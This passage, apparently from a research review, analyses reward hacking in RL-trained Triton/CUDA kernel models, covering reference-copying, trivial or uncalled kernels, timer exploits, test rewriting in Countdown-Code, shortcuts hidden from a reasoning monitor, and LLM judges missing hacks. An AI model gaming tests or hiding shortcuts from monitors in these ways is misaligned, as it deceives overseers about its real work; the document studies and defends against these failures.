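The judge's instructions have five rules. All the core computation must be in Triton, the kernel must not merely copy its input or add zero to it, and it must not skip a necessary step, such as computing the mean in layer normalisation. The last two rules are about quality, and require the kernel to address a known performance bottleneck and use the GPU's parallelism efficiently. The judge can therefore reject an honest kernel for bad design and accept one that gives wrong answers or doesn't compile.

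The main measure is again pass@10, the share of tasks with at least one success in ten tries. It is a generous measure. On Level 2, for example, Qwen3-8B produced a valid answer on 7% of tasks with one try and on 38% with ten. A model can therefore have a high pass@10 score and still give many invalid answers, but a very low score means that it almost never produces a valid one.

| Model | Parameters | Kernel training | Level 1, ten tries | Level 2, ten tries | Level 2, one try |
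|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | None | 99% | 38% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | None | 100% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | None | 100% | 36% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120B | General model | 100% | 39% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 685B | General model | 100% | 31% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 | Undisclosed | General model | 100% | 34% | 16% |
| KernelLLM | 8B | Fine-tuning only | 42% | 3% | 0% |
| AutoTriton's base model | 8B | None | 91% | 49% | Not given |
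| AutoTriton | 8B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 97% | 11% | 1% |
| TritonRL before reinforcement learning, taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 8B | Fine-tuning only | 100% | 55% | 22% |
| TritonRL, taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 8B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 100% | 63% | 28% |
| TritonRL before reinforcement learning, taught by gpt-oss-120B | 8B | Fine-tuning only | 100% | 88% | 41% |
| TritonRL, taught by gpt-oss-120B | 8B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 100% | 91% | 49% |

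On single operations, nearly every model could produce a valid answer within ten tries. On Level 2, the Qwen3 models and the three larger general models all failed to produce one within ten tries on at least 60% of tasks. The share of valid answers is about the same at 8 billion parameters as at 685 billion, so invalid answers aren't limited to small models.

Adding the function check cut the share of Level 2 tasks on which Qwen3-32B got at least one correct answer from 68% to 2%. The share fell from 77% to 1% for Qwen3-14B and from 56% to zero for Qwen3-8B. Nearly all the answers that passed the tests therefore failed the function check, most likely because they left important work to PyTorch. If one of these models had been trained with reinforcement learning on Level 2 tasks, with only the tests as a reward, almost all the answers reinforced in the first steps would have been of this kind.

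But the low Level 2 figures don't measure how often models hacked, because a model could follow the prompt exactly and still fail. Woo and colleagues gave every model a version of the original KernelBench prompt, which explicitly allows models to leave some operations unchanged, but their judge treated leaving core computation in PyTorch as cheating.

The wording of the prompt may matter a lot. To make TritonRL's fine-tuning examples, Woo and colleagues asked the teacher models to replace "as many PyTorch operators as possible". Before any reinforcement learning, the student trained on gpt-oss-120B's examples got valid answers on 88% of Level 2 tasks, while gpt-oss-120B got 39% under the permissive prompt. Perhaps the teacher often replaced every operator when asked to, and the student kept doing so under the permissive prompt. That seems likelier than an 8-billion-parameter student being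 so much better than its teacher at writing complete kernels, but it is a guess, because Woo and colleagues don't report how many of the teachers' examples were valid.

### AutoTriton before and after

The audit's most useful comparison is between AutoTriton and its base model, since both had the same prompt and the same judge. The share of Level 2 tasks with valid answers fell from 49% for the base model to 11% for AutoTriton. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, the share of Level 2 tasks on which the model passed the ordinary tests rose from 11% to 45% over the same training. So the model became much better at producing code that passed, but much less likely to attempt the whole task in Triton.

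The base model's attempts show why training might push it toward writing kernels for only part of a task. It produced a valid answer on 49% of Level 2 tasks, one that also compiled on 12%, and one that was also correct on 1%, so its honest attempts nearly always scored zero. AutoTriton's reward was 1 for any correct answer that passed the format rule, so a kernel for the ReLU alone earned as much as one for both the ReLU and the convolution.

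Woo and colleagues trained the same base model with the TritonRL method, including the function check in the reward, and got the opposite result. Valid answers on Level 2 rose to 86% of tasks and correct ones to 17%, so the base model could learn to attempt more of the work itself.

We can't tell how much of AutoTriton's drop from 49% to 11% came from reinforcement learning, because Woo and colleagues didn't audit the version that had only fine-tuning. They did audit that version of TritonRL, and reinforcement learning improved the result slightly, from 55% to 63% with one teacher and from 88% to 91% with the other.

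Differences of that size don't mean much. TritonRL gives separate rewards to the part of an answer that plans the kernel and the part that contains the code. Woo and colleagues tried four ways of dividing the two rewards, running each once. All four runs started from the model at 55% and used the function check, and they ended between 39% and 63%. AutoTriton's fall of 38 points is larger than that 24-point spread, so it's unlikely to be noise.

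### KernelLLM and the compiler's examples

KernelLLM had the lowest score in the audit, and it had no reinforcement learning on kernels. *KernelLLM* (Fisches, Paliskara and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 pairs of PyTorch programs and Triton versions, plus some synthetic examples. Earlier reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is also an unlikely explanation for its score, because Llama 3.1 is older than the Llama 3.2 model that *From Rebound to Remedy* chose in order to avoid such earlier training.

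The training examples offer a better explanation. Many came from `torch.compile`, PyTorch's own compiler, which turns ordinary PyTorch programs into faster code. Woo and colleagues print one from KernelBook, the public dataset behind KernelLLM. The task is a convolution with a bias, and the compiler's answer comes down to this:

```python
def call(x, weight, bias):
    y = extern_kernels.convolution(x, weight)  # existing library
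    add_bias_kernel[grid](y, bias)             # Triton kernel
    return y
```

The work is divided the same way as in AutoTriton's answers. This makes sense for a compiler, whose job is to produce fast code, but it is a misleading example of how to write a convolution in Triton. Fisches and colleagues list as a limitation that the model's code resembles compiler output and often lacks a meaningful kernel.

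So imitation can produce this behaviour without any reward. Woo and colleagues found that invalid code was more common in both KernelLLM and AutoTriton than in their base models. The 3% figure needs some care because KernelLLM passed the ordinary tests on only 4% of Level 2 tasks in the audit, so most of its answers there were broken and would have received no test-based reward. An unfamiliar prompt may also have lowered its score. KernelLLM solved 51.8% of Level 1 tasks when Fisches and colleagues gave it ten tries and used their own prompt format, but 34% when Woo and colleagues tested it, even without the function check.

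AutoTriton's fine-tuning data had a similar source. Li, Wang and colleagues took some of their examples from `torch.compile`, had a language model tidy up the code, and kept those that gave the same outputs as PyTorch. That check removes incorrect code but would keep the convolution example above. Some of AutoTriton's reliance on PyTorch may therefore have come from its examples rather than its reward.

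TritonRL shows that fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Woo and colleagues also took their tasks from KernelBook, but replaced the compiler's answers with new ones from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The share of valid answers on Level 2 rose from the base model's 38% in both cases.

### How a few bad examples can matter

The kernel projects changed several things at once, so they can't show how much a habit learned in fine-tuning contributes to later hacking. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simpler setting in *Countdown-Code*. The model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. It can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that everything passes. Because the puzzle is simple arithmetic, a program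 can tell exactly which answers are hacks.

Khalifa and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on eight models without any fine-tuning. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, although the loophole was open throughout.

They then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But during reinforcement learning, hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to 80–90% of answers. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same examples but kept solving the puzzles honestly.

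This comparison alone can't separate the effect of the hacked examples from the effect of fine-tuning in general. A second experiment helps separate the two. Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and models trained on more hacked examples began hacking sooner.

The examples also seem to have affected which hack the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not, changed the target to a number it could reach.

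Therefore, even if a model rarely used a hack before reinforcement learning, the reward alone may not have taught it. AutoTriton's 4 answers out of 100 could reflect an earlier habit that the fine-tuning data preserved, and the reward could then have increased the number to 25. That would still count as learning in the sense used here, because the reward made the behaviour more common, but the training data may also have contributed.

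### Is an untrained model failing or hacking?

One objection is that much of this isn't hacking. A model that writes PyTorch when asked for a Triton kernel has failed to follow an instruction, perhaps because it can barely write Triton. Calling this a hack suggests that the model was pursuing a reward, when no reward was involved.

The results from models without kernel training should not be counted as reward hacks. The base model's 66 answers on TritonBench-T were failures, and nearly all of them would have scored zero. The answers behind the Level 2 figures for Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and the others often weren't even failures, given what the prompt allowed.

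The objection is much weaker once training begins, because rewarding a failure can make it persist. Baronio and colleagues point out that when a model can't write a correct kernel, the hacked answers are probably the only ones in their group that score above zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation strengthens this effect. If one answer in a group of 16 copies the reference and the other 15 score zero, the copy gets an advantage of about 3.9, whatever its score. If half the group succeeds with equal scores, each success gets an advantage of 1. So training pushes the model hardest towards copying when it is worst at the real task. Baronio and colleagues gave this as their reason for switching from the 7-billion-parameter model to QwQ-32B, which could produce more genuine successes.

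Ordinary failures should become rarer as a model gets better at the task. But in the AutoTriton run without the format rule, answers with no kernel became more common after the model had learned to write kernels. Rewarding plain PyTorch explains this better than incompetence does, and it could have had this effect without the model intending to cheat.

How often a model hacks before training is a poor predictor of how soon hacking will become dominant during training. Deng and colleagues found that in some cases a model that hacked more before training took substantially longer to reach the point where half its answers were hacks, while in others a model that rarely hacked at first reached it quickly. The order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of answers per task all affected the timing. Their models were small and the tasks weren't kernels, but the result is a reason not to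 use the audit's figures for untrained models to predict how reinforcement learning would change them.

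## Why short training runs were enough

Kevin's final training run lasted only 40 steps, and AutoTriton's about 98. Runs this short were enough for reward hacking because one step can cover hundreds of answers, and the models already wrote some fallback hacks before reinforcement learning began. Once a hack earns reward, training can make it common within tens of steps, particularly if the same hack works on every task.

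### How long the runs were

Each training step covers one batch of answers. Baronio and colleagues updated the model twice per batch, so Kevin's 40 training steps included 80 updates, or gradient steps.

| Run | Steps | Answers per step | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 40 | 8 tasks × 16 attempts × 4 turns = 512 | 20,480 |
| AutoTriton | About 98 | 64 tasks, number of answers per task not given | Unknown |
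| Dr. Kernel | 300 | 16 tasks × 16 attempts × up to 3 turns = up to 768 | Up to 230,400 |

AutoTriton's figure comes from one pass over 6,302 tasks in batches of 64, which took Li, Wang and colleagues about 32 hours on 16 GPUs. The Dr. Kernel row rests on the assumption that the paper's batch size of 16 is the number of tasks per batch.

Because a full Kevin run took several days on eight GPUs, Baronio and colleagues stopped training at 40 to 50 steps so they could compare different settings. In longer runs, the model also tended to start producing repetitive nonsense.

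Forty steps were still enough to change the model a lot. On new tasks, the share of attempts with at least one correct kernel in eight turns rose from 11% for QwQ-32B to 46% for Kevin. Training also had unintended effects. QwQ-32B always starts its reasoning with "Okay," but after about 40 steps it sometimes wrote "Okay Amigos" or "Okay Holy crap" instead. When Baronio and colleagues penalised a 14-billion-parameter model for long answers, it stopped writing out its reasoning within 10 steps.

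### How soon a rare hack turns up

Suppose a model writes a certain hack once in 1,000 answers. The chance that a batch of 512 contains at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵¹², or about 40%. After five batches it is 92%. The same calculation for other rates, using Kevin's run length, gives:

| How often the model writes the hack | Chance of at least one in a step | Chance of at least one in 40 steps | Expected number in 40 steps |
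|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | Almost 100% | 205 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | Almost 100% | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 87% | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 19% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 2% | 0.02 |

This calculation treats all 512 answers as independent, which isn't quite right. In Kevin's training, the model sees its earlier answers to a task, so a model that copies the reference in its first turn may well do so again in the next three. If copies always came in fours, a batch would have only 128 independent chances to produce them, and the 40% probability would fall to 12%, though the expected number of copies would stay the same.

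Fallback hacks were far more common than 1 in 1,000. AutoTriton's fine-tuned model left out the Triton kernel in 4 of 100 answers on KernelBench Level 1. At that rate, a batch of 64 tasks would contain two or three such answers even with one answer per task, although only those that passed the tests could earn a reward.

We don't know how often an untrained mid-sized model would write a timing hack. If only one answer in a million contained one, Kevin's run would almost certainly never have produced any, and training would have had nothing to reinforce. This is another reason not to conclude much from the lack of reported timing hacks in Kevin.

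To be reinforced, a hack must also earn a higher reward than other answers in its group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group "silent" if all its answers get the same reward. For a group of G answers, each with probability p of success, the chance of silence is p^G + (1 − p)^G. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 are silent. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rates on about 215,000 maths problems and found that 32% of groups of 16 would be silent, compared with 17% of groups of 64.

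If every honest attempt at a hard kernel task fails, one accepted copy of the reference is enough to give the group a training signal. Larger groups are more likely to contain such a copy. This fits a result from Deng and colleagues, who varied the number of answers per task from 16 to 64 and found that hacking took over sooner with more answers.

### When a copy beats a real kernel

How strongly training reinforces a copy depends on the other answers in its group, because an answer's advantage is its score relative to the group's average. The examples below use groups of 16 and Kevin's scoring, in which a correct answer gets 0.3 plus its speedup. They leave out the hack checks in Kevin's final run, which gave copies a score of zero.

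| Group of 16 | Advantage of each copy | Advantage of each honest kernel | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, 15 failures | 3.87 | None in group | −0.26 |
| 1 copy, 5 honest kernels at 0.5× speed, 10 failures | 2.19 | 1.06 | −0.75 |
| 1 copy, 5 honest kernels at 1.5× speed, 10 failures | 0.78 | 1.38 | −0.77 |
| 11 copies, 5 honest kernels at 0.5× speed | 0.67 | −1.48 | None in group |

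The first row is the earlier example of a lone copy, whose exact advantage is √15. With five working kernels at half PyTorch's speed, the copy scores 1.3, each working kernel 0.8 and each failure 0. The mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation 0.44, so the copy's advantage is (1.3 − 0.33) ÷ 0.44, or about 2.19, roughly twice that of each working kernel.

Training still reinforces the genuine kernels in this group, and the five of them together get more reinforcement than the one copy. But the copy gets more than each genuine kernel does, so copying grows faster relative to how common it was. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical paper on noisy rewards, compares this process to natural selection, in which types with above-average fitness spread. The process can lead to the situation in the last row of the table, where copies have replaced the failures and raised the average so much that a slow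 but genuine kernel gets a strongly negative advantage, and training starts to remove it.

Training favors honest kernels over the copy once they run faster than PyTorch. At exactly PyTorch's speed, the two are tied. At 1.5 times PyTorch's speed, an honest kernel gets 1.38 and the copy gets 0.78. Training still reinforces the copy for a while because it scores higher than the failures, but the share of honest kernels grows faster.

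Only about a third of Kevin's successful attempts beat PyTorch. Kevin's average speedup on new tasks was 0.40, with failed attempts counted as zero, and 46% of attempts succeeded. A successful attempt therefore averaged about 0.87 times PyTorch's speed, even counting only the fastest kernel from its eight turns. If copies of the PyTorch code had earned reward, a copy would usually have scored higher than an honest kernel, even at the end of training.

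Kevin gives each turn a share of the scores from later turns, so training can also reward the steps that lead up to a copy. If all 64 answers to a task fail except for one copy in a final turn, the copy gets an advantage of about 7.3 and the failed draft just before it gets 2.8. Training would then reinforce giving up on a broken kernel and falling back on PyTorch.

A successful timing hack makes honest speed barely matter. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains one hack with a score of 374, five honest kernels at 1.5× speed and ten failures. The hack gets a normalized score of 3.87, the maximum possible in a group of 16 when scores are divided by the standard deviation. The honest kernels get −0.24 and the failures −0.26, so good kernels are scored almost the same as broken ones.

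### How a rewarded hack spreads

A simple calculation shows why hacking can seem absent and then take over quickly. In it, the language model either produces the rewarded behaviour, with probability p, or fails. *Rate or Fate?* derives that p changes at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]² times the difference between the average advantages of success and failure. With a fixed reward for success and large groups, that difference is 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)), so the rate is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5. A behaviour at 50% therefore grows about 127 times as fast, in percentage points per step, as one at 1%.

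Clipping alone can't stop a rare behaviour from becoming common within 40 steps. Kevin's upper limit was 28%, and 25 successive increases of 28% would raise a token's probability from 1 in 1,000 to almost 1 in 2. This calculation doesn't predict how fast a hack would spread, because a hack consists of many tokens and wouldn't appear in every batch.

The simple model also treats each task separately, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Sharing parameters probably helps fallback hacks more than honest kernels, because a good way to speed up a convolution may be little use for a softmax, but inheriting from the reference works for both. Kevin's run drew 320 tasks from a pool of 180, so each task came up less than twice on average, but a hack the model learned on one task could still earn reward on the next.

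There is some evidence that hacking carries over between tasks in this way. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on their number puzzles and then tested them on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate there was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning on the puzzles. The hack also changed, from overriding the test to writing code tailored to the visible test cases.

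The number of training steps before hacking takes over varies a lot, even for one recipe. Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the median step at which hacks reached half the answers in five other runs, and their prediction was off by about 24% on average. Training on easy tasks before hard ones made hacking worse, while a better order of the same problems let the model train for 96.6% longer before hacking took over. So a count like 40 or 100 steps applies to a particular recipe and isn't a general threshold for hacking.

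### Without the division by the standard deviation

Dropping the division, as Dr. Kernel's training method does, doesn't help honest kernels compete with copies in the same group, because the division scales all their advantages equally. In the group with five kernels at half speed, the copy's advantage would be 0.97 and each kernel's 0.47, so the copy's would still be about twice as large.

Dropping the division makes a lone success count for less. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantage shrinks by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of 8, and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. In a group of 16 with a reward of 1 for success, the factor is about 4.

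Dropping the division by the standard deviation shrinks other advantages too, so it is more useful to compare groups. Bay and Yearick prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a group's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation if the method divides by it, and to the square of the standard deviation if not. In a group of 16, a single success gives a standard deviation of 0.24, while an even split gives 0.5. The group with one success therefore has 48% as much weight as the evenly split group if the method divides, and 23% if it doesn't.

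Removing the division makes training reinforce hacks less on tasks where nothing else works, but it weakens the reinforcement of rare honest successes just as much. Bay and Yearick simulated 150 training steps on 6,000 tasks, using a single adjustable number for each task instead of a language model. On the quarter of tasks that were hardest at the start, the success rate reached 99% with the division and 88% without it.

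Dropping the division also makes the size of the reward matter again. Under Kevin's score, a lone copy would get an advantage of 1.22 instead of 3.87, but an answer with a fake speedup of 374 would get about 350. The cap on speedup in Dr. Kernel therefore matters more.

Liu and colleagues also left each answer's own reward out of the average, which strengthens the signal from rare successes only slightly. Bay and Yearick show that, in a group of G answers, this change multiplies every advantage by G ÷ (G − 1), which is 1.07 for a group of 16. A slightly higher learning rate would have the same effect. The difference could be larger in later turns, where groups are smaller because some attempts have dropped out.

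### Dr. Kernel with and without the hack check

Comparing Dr. Kernel's runs with and without the hack check also gives a time scale. Both runs started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned on kernel code. They measured the share of Level 2 answers that passed the check, were correct and ran at least as fast as PyTorch.

This share stopped rising after about 50 steps without the check, but kept rising for much longer with it. It was 8.8% after fine-tuning and reached 46% in the final 8-billion-parameter Dr. Kernel, which also had later changes to its reward and sampling.

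Training can stall for reasons other than hacking. Kevin's single-turn run levelled off after 50 steps, which Baronio and colleagues attribute to the model having no chance to fix nearly correct kernels. In *Dr. Kernel*, a run with the hack check but the ordinary group average stalled after about 200 steps. The useful evidence comes from comparing two runs that differ only in the check, but Liu and colleagues show just one run of each kind and don't report how many hacks the unchecked model was producing when it stalled.

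The reported hack rate for the 14-billion-parameter model, which was trained with the check, fell steadily on Level 2 tasks from about 20% at the start of reinforcement learning to about 3%. Reinforcement learning can spread a hack, but here it reduced hacking because the check marked hacked answers as incorrect, so they earned no reward.

The 20% came before any reinforcement learning on kernels, when the model had only been trained to imitate GPT-5 on about 8,000 conversations in which GPT-5 wrote a kernel and revised it over five turns. Liu and colleagues don't give GPT-5's own hack rate or say whether they removed hacked answers from these examples. The model may have learned to hack from GPT-5, or it may have learned to write answers that looked like Triton code without reliably getting a kernel to run.

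Either way, reinforcement learning didn't have to discover this hack. If 20% of answers are hacked, about 97% of groups of 16 would contain at least one hacked answer. Liu and colleagues don't report the 8-billion-parameter model's starting rate, but if it was similar, the unchecked run could have begun reinforcing hacks in its first step, and a stall after 50 steps is not surprising. Even at the final rate of 3%, about 39% of groups would contain a hack, so a model trained with the check could probably relearn the hack quickly if someone switched the check off.

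### When hacking barely grows

Short runs don't always produce hacking, even when the problems have loopholes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, such as changing the inputs from which the harness computes the expected answer. The researchers trained mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits, and other settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In the training run shown, the measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward, and some of that rise came from honest answers with bugs that weak tests had accepted.

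EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily carry hacking over from one problem to another. To test this, it fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 of 26 exploits and evaluated them on the other 13. When the prompt didn't mention hacking, gpt-oss-20b exploited about 25% of the new cases, and Qwen3-32B exploited less than 5%.

The model family can't be the full explanation, because Deng and colleagues saw hacking take over in even smaller Qwen3 models. The number of different exploits may matter more. Their programming tasks had only two kinds of loophole, so a hack that worked on one task could work on many others. With 26 kinds, a model that learns one exploit gains nothing on most other problems. KernelBench without hack checks is closer to the two-loophole case, because every task comes with a reference that the model can copy.

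## How complete and reliable the published reports are

The reports on kernel training are good evidence that particular hacks happened, but poor evidence of how often. Several groups print the hacked code, so anyone who reads Python can check it. Fewer report rates, and a rate covers only the hacks that the group's detector could catch. For example, 6%, about 10% or 35% of AutoTriton's Level 1 answers fail a hack check, depending on the check.

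### What the projects disclose

A typical report describes the hacked code, the weakness in the test harness and the rule that the researchers added. Baronio and colleagues, for example, explain how they repaired KernelBench for Kevin but give no hacking rate from before or after the repairs, so we can't tell even roughly how many hacked answers their rules removed. Li, Sun and colleagues do give a count for one of CUDA-L1's hacks, which fooled the timer in 82 answers, but they don't say when in training they counted.

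Few groups show how hacking changed during training. Liu and colleagues plot the hacking rate of their 14-billion-parameter model, and Woo and colleagues plot the share of valid answers over 166 training iterations. Hacked answers earned no reward in either run, so the curves show only how a check reduces hacking. The closest evidence on how hacking spreads without a check comes from AutoTriton, whose answers without a kernel rose from 4 to 25, but Li, Wang and colleagues give no figures for the steps in between.

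Few projects repeat their training runs. Woo and colleagues list their use of single runs as a limitation, and the key comparisons in *AUTOTRITON* and *Dr. Kernel* also come from single runs.

Woo and colleagues advertise training "without cheating" in their title, and Liu and colleagues advertise reinforcement learning "done right". Both groups also present a hack check as one of their main contributions, which gives them more reason to document the hacks it stops than to look for the ones it misses. Still, both report some failures. For example, Woo and colleagues print an answer from TritonRL's training in which the model wrote a real Triton kernel for two steps of a graph network but left another matrix multiplication to PyTorch.

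*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, an October 2026 report from the frontier developer Google, describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. By comparison, Li, Wang and colleagues print hacked code without the reasoning that led to it, as do Liu and colleagues, so readers can't tell whether the models described the hacks as shortcuts. But Google doesn't release Gemini's weights, so nobody outside the company can recount the shortcuts with a different detector.

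### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The kernel groups publish this much detail partly because speed is their main result, and a hacked speedup is worthless. The Japanese company Sakana AI showed this in February 2025, when it announced the AI CUDA Engineer and claimed kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch.

The AI CUDA Engineer uses existing language models to translate PyTorch into CUDA, tests the results and builds new attempts on the best ones. It doesn't train the models, so its scores only determine which code it keeps, but selecting code by score can also favour hacks.

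Outsiders tested Sakana AI's kernels and couldn't confirm the speedups. In an update dated 24 February, the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that "the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The newsletter Import AI (2025) attributes the same words to a Twitter user who had examined the kernels, but they are probably Sakana's, because Hackster quotes them as part of a longer company statement.

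The exploit sounds like the KernelBench bug that left the reference's output in memory. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) lists that bug among KernelBench's flaws. It also lists a case where the harness accepted a kernel whose threads read each other's results without the necessary safeguard, which looks like an ordinary programming mistake rather than an attempt to exploit the harness.

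Sakana's researchers later returned to the problem in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange et al., 2025). They found that their system's speedups on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2, which appeared to beat Kevin's easily, came largely from loopholes in KernelBench. These loopholes produced fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some kernels hard-coded the output for particular inputs, and others relied on assumptions about the network's weights.

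*Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that the average speedup fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times once Lange and colleagues excluded the contaminated tasks. This cut the average gain over PyTorch by about three quarters, from 213% to 49%. Kevin and CUDA-L1 both came out within months of Sakana's admission, when readers had good reason to ask how a group had measured its speedups.

### One model and three detectors

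AutoTriton is the best case for comparing detectors because its weights are public and two other groups have tested it. The results for Level 1 look inconsistent at first:

| Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' keyword count | Answers without the `@triton.jit` line, one answer per task | 6% |
| Dr. Kernel's launch check | Answers that launch no Triton kernel when they run | About 10% |
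| TritonRL's verifier, one try | Answers that fail the verifier | 35% |
| TritonRL's verifier, ten tries | Tasks with at least one correct answer | 87% without the function check, 57% with it |

The 6%, 10% and 35% can all be right, because the methods reach different verdicts on the same code:

| Answer | Keyword count: hack? | Launch check: hack? | TritonRL's verifier: hack? |
|---|---|---|---|
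| PyTorch with no Triton kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PyTorch plus an uncalled kernel | No | Yes | Yes |
| PyTorch plus a kernel that copies the result | No | No | Yes |
| Real kernel for a cheap step, PyTorch for the rest | No | No | Yes |
| Complete but badly parallelised kernel | No | No | Possibly |
| Real kernel on a stream that the timer doesn't measure | No | No | No rule against it |

The fall from 87% to 57% means that on 30 of the 100 tasks, at least one of AutoTriton's ten tries passed the ordinary tests, but none also passed the function check. It therefore isn't a hacking rate.

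The difference between the detectors is much larger on Level 2. Liu and colleagues found that 30.6% of AutoTriton's answers there were correct, launched a Triton kernel and ran at least as fast as PyTorch. Woo and colleagues found no Level 2 task on which AutoTriton produced a valid answer that fast, even with ten tries. The groups' different GPUs and possibly different prompts can hardly explain a gap between 30.6% and zero. In Woo and colleagues' evaluation, AutoTriton passed the ordinary tests on 94% of Level 2 tasks, but on only 1% with the function check. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about answers that use a real kernel for only part of the task.

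Both groups were testing a competitor, and Woo and colleagues tested it with the verifier they had used to train their own model. They did repeat the Level 1 evaluation with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. AutoTriton's result fell from 57% to 54%, while the version of TritonRL taught by DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 78%, so the choice of judge made little difference. But Opus 4.5 received the same instructions as the original judge, so this test can't show whether the rules were fair.

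The evidence on the verifier's accuracy is also limited. Woo and colleagues found false-positive and false-negative rates of 2% each on 4,000 Level 1 kernels, taking Opus 4.5's labels as the truth. They also compared the verifier with human labels, but on only 22 kernels. The error rates they reported for that comparison, 5% and 9%, look like one mistake of one kind and two of the other. Three mistakes in 22 is compatible with a true overall error rate anywhere from about 3% to 35%. Neither comparison tested the verifier on Level 2, where it affects the results most.

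Liu and colleagues criticise language-model judges as imprecise and prefer to observe the code as it runs. Observing the code makes their 10% figure easier to interpret, but the figure is a lower bound because dummy kernels pass their check.

### Is lazy optimisation a hack?

Liu and colleagues use the term "lazy optimization" for an answer whose kernel is real but does only a trivial part of the work. In one example, the kernel took up 0.014% of the GPU time, compared with 86.15% in a better answer.

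There is a decent case that replacing only the easiest operation isn't a hack. The output is correct, the kernel runs, and the timer measures all the work, so a measured 2% speedup over PyTorch is real. KernelBench's original prompt also lets the model choose which operations to replace, so a model that picks the easiest one has done the task poorly but hasn't evaded it.

A kernel that does 0.014% of the work looks more like a hack when the prompt asks for a complete Triton version, because it then serves mainly to get PyTorch code past a check for Triton. There seems to be little reason to accept it while rejecting a kernel that copies PyTorch's result.

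The task's instructions have to determine whether code is a violation, because the same code can be legitimate in another task. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PyTorch's addition routine. Calling it defeats the purpose if the task is to write a custom addition kernel, but is fine if the task is to write a custom matrix multiplication and the rules allow a library routine for adding the bias afterwards.

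By this standard, AutoTriton's lazy answers to its developers' own prompt are borderline, because that prompt doesn't clearly require a full replacement. The lazy answers in Woo and colleagues' evaluation aren't hacks, because the prompt there allowed such answers, so the fall from 94% to 1% doesn't measure how often the model cheated.

Lazy optimisation still weakens claims about speed. When Liu and colleagues required kernels to beat PyTorch by 20% instead of just matching it, AutoTriton's success rate on Level 2 fell from 30.6% to 9.2%. GPT-5's fell less, from 46.7% to 28.6%.

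The project adds a bonus for the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels, so it doesn't have to decide what counts as a hack. An answer that matches PyTorch's speed earns about 2.00 if its kernels cover 0.014% of the time, and 2.86 if they cover 86%. The project also drops answers with a share below 30% from training, keeps all those above 40%, and keeps some in between. The final 8-billion-parameter model beat PyTorch by at least 20% in 20.0% of its Level 2 answers, up from 5.6% before reinforcement learning.

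Most of these gains disappear against a better baseline. When Liu and colleagues let PyTorch's compiler optimise the reference, the share of answers that were at least 20% faster fell from 25.6% to 1.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 28.6% to 3.6% for GPT-5. So an answer can be free of hacks and still have little practical value, because the compiler would have produced much of the speedup anyway.

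### Hacks that the checks missed

During CUDA-L1's training, Li, Sun and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as a judge to detect hacks. They kept a database of known hacks and showed the judge the three most similar ones with each answer. Even with these examples, the judge caught only a little over 60% of the hacks.

If the judge had been the only protection against the 82 timing hacks, it would have missed about 33 of them at a 60% catch rate, and those would have made up 16% of the remaining answers. Repairing the timer was a much better solution because it removed the false speedup whether or not the judge recognised the trick.

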